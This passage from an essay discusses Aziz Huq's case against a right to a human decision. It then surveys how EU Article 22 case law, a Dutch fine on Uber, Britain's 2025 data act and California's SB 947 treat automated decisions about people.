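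Huq also argues that unexpected facts often don't matter, because the law lists in advance which facts count. That doesn't answer Taylor's complaint, because she was asking the agency to correct false information, not to consider a new kind of fact.

Huq's best reply is that correcting one case at a time can leave a bad system running. If the background check confuses people with similar names, an appeal may help Taylor but not the thousands who never appeal. Huq expects wealth, class and access to information to influence who appeals. An agency should therefore test the whole system and fix what it finds. But it can also hear appeals, which are one way to learn that something is wrong and may help Taylor, who needs somewhere to live while the system is being fixed.

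### Reasons, individuals and social power

Huq rejects the claim that the state must give reasons before it uses force or withdraws support, because it often doesn't give them. The US Supreme Court, for instance, turns down most cases without explanation. An algorithm's designers also have reasons for what they build, though they form them in advance. This is a fair defence of the general rule, but it doesn't show that the agency applied it correctly to Taylor. She needs the kind of explanation that Vredenburgh argues for, which a human decider might also fail to give her.

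Others object that an algorithm judges people by what is true of a group, not by what they did. Huq thinks this matters for blame but not for prediction, and illustrates the difference with a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. A friend who sees a blue screen has evidence about that moment, while the owner, guessing from elsewhere that the screen is blue, has only the odds to go on. If a court fined people on such odds, an innocent person would be as likely to pay as a guilty one with the same profile, so the fine wouldn't deter anyone.

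Huq treats deterrence as the state's interest and so doubts that individuals can complain about losing it. But individuals also have an interest in being able to avoid punishment by behaving well. A driver who loses his account because his trips resemble those of people who cheat can reasonably ask for evidence that he cheated. He can make the same demand of a manager who fires him on a hunch, so his right is to a certain kind of evidence, which a machine could supply. Most government algorithms make predictions, such as whether a defendant will return for trial, and the driver's objection doesn't apply to those.

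Human involvement might also benefit society as a whole. If an army needs a person to approve each drone strike, for example, it may carry out fewer. A right to demand a human might also give people some power against governments and large companies. Huq shares the concern about power but doubts that scattered individuals could do much with such a right. People have had rights over their personal data for years, and they still give it away for small rewards. Breaking up concentrations of power would address the problem more directly.

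### A right to a better decision

Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a well-calibrated forecast gives probabilities that match actual rates, so about 30% of the people given a 30% chance of reoffending do reoffend. Huq also wants the system to respect privacy, equality and fair procedure. A person who suspected a flaw could go to court to have the system tested and repaired.

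The law professor Cary Coglianese sums up the idea in the title of his review for The Regulatory Review, *A Right to a Better Decision*. The better decision could come from a person or a machine. He expects that people may one day demand a right to a machine decision, especially if officials treat them carelessly or keep them waiting for years. As evidence that people can be happy without a human, he cites eBay's automated system for settling disputes, whose users are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. But that may only be because frequent customers have more disputes, and a dispute over a second-hand camera is much less serious than losing a pension.

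If people have a right to a better decision, someone must also decide what counts as better. Huq concedes that machines are unsuitable for questions with a moral element, which excludes much of what courts do. Current language models can discuss such questions at length, unlike the systems Huq had in mind in 2020, but this doesn't entitle them or their makers to decide how much liberty a person should lose.

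### Which grounds survive

Huq succeeds against a general right to a human decision, but three narrower claims survive.

Taylor has the firmest claim to a human. Anyone who loses something important should be able to present facts to someone who can change the result and must explain how they used those facts. For now, this should usually be a person, because people are better at noticing that a file is about the wrong Catherine Taylor or that an assessor left something out. If an automated appeal system found more such mistakes than officials did, applicants would have little reason to insist on an official, provided that a person was still accountable for the system.

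When a decision depends on values, as the length of a criminal sentence does, people can insist that someone with proper authority make it. If the decision condemns them, they can also ask that person to face them and give reasons. Neither claim entitles them to stop that person from using a decision aid. For example, a defendant could accept that the judge will read a forecast but object to letting the forecast determine the sentence.

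Only patients have a fairly general claim to refuse the aid itself. That claim comes from their authority over their own bodies, not from any defect in machines, and it is weaker when refusing would endanger someone else. A man with suspected tuberculosis might have good reasons to refuse to let AI read his chest X-ray, but his neighbours could be infected if the disease is missed.

### What European law protects

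Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-known legal version of the right. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person bring in a human, give their side and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

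The word "solely" excludes most decision aids from Article 22. A radiologist who looks at a scan, considers the AI's reading and then writes her own report has made a human decision, so the article doesn't entitle her patient to refuse the use of AI. Huq notes that European regulators take this view in their guidance when a person reviews the output and also considers other factors. They require the review to be meaningful but don't specify what that involves.

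In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some scores. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by calling its system a decision aid if the person with the final say nearly always follows it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

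In February 2025, the same court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the credit agency had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula wasn't enough. If the agency claims trade secrets, it has to show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. The ruling helps people contest a decision, but it doesn't let them refuse the check.

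In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision just as well. That would make automated decisions easier to justify, but people would keep the right to bring in a human afterwards.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and for not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. According to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), humans played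 no part in these decisions.

Uber disputes part of this, saying that it never automated permanent removals and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also argued that the fine was disproportionate because low ratings led it to deactivate only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. The regulator had set the fine as a fraction of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. Uber appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by 8 October.

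Even a brief suspension is serious for a driver who depends on the app, because he earns nothing from it until the suspension ends. An accusation of fraud concerns something that has already happened, so a driver who took a detour to avoid a closed road should be able to say so. Article 22 may get him a person who will listen, but it doesn't stop Uber from collecting his ratings, scoring his trips or showing the results to the employee who decides.

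### Britain and California

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but Parliament replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies now have more freedom to automate important decisions, as long as they don't use sensitive data. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The company must tell the person about the decision, let them respond, and let them contest it and get a human to intervene. So people in Britain can usually get a human to review a decision, but they have less power than people in France to stop a company from automating it.

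California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), the law prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information.

The blog post *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) collects the details from law firms' summaries. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. The reviewer can use sources such as managers' evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer can't use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate. Employees learn of the system's role only after the decision, and can then ask for a description of the data it used. An earlier bill would have required advance notice, but Newsom vetoed it in 2025.

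SmarterArticles doubts that this will change much, and cites an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore that had about 2,500 full-time staff and dismissed roughly 300 for inefficiency in a little over a year. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that supervisors could override it. SB 947 requires more than an unused power to override, because a supervisor has to find evidence that supports the dismissal. But that evidence might be the same system's earlier warnings, kept in the worker's personnel file.

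Enforcement may also be weak. Employees can't sue under the law, and penalties go up to $500 per violation. If each unlawful dismissal counted as one violation, 300 of them would cost an employer at most $150,000. A large company might spend more than that reviewing every case properly.

SB 947 gives employees no right to refuse scoring or monitoring. A warehouse worker who objects to software that times her breaks gets a human review only if her employer relies primarily on that software to discipline her.

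*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections (2026)* reports that the same package lets doctors use their own professional judgement when AI tools are used in patient care. A doctor can therefore disregard an AI's advice, but the package doesn't give her patient a right to make her do so. It also bars lawyers from handing core work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. Their clients therefore get a human's work whether or not they want it, and may pay more for it.
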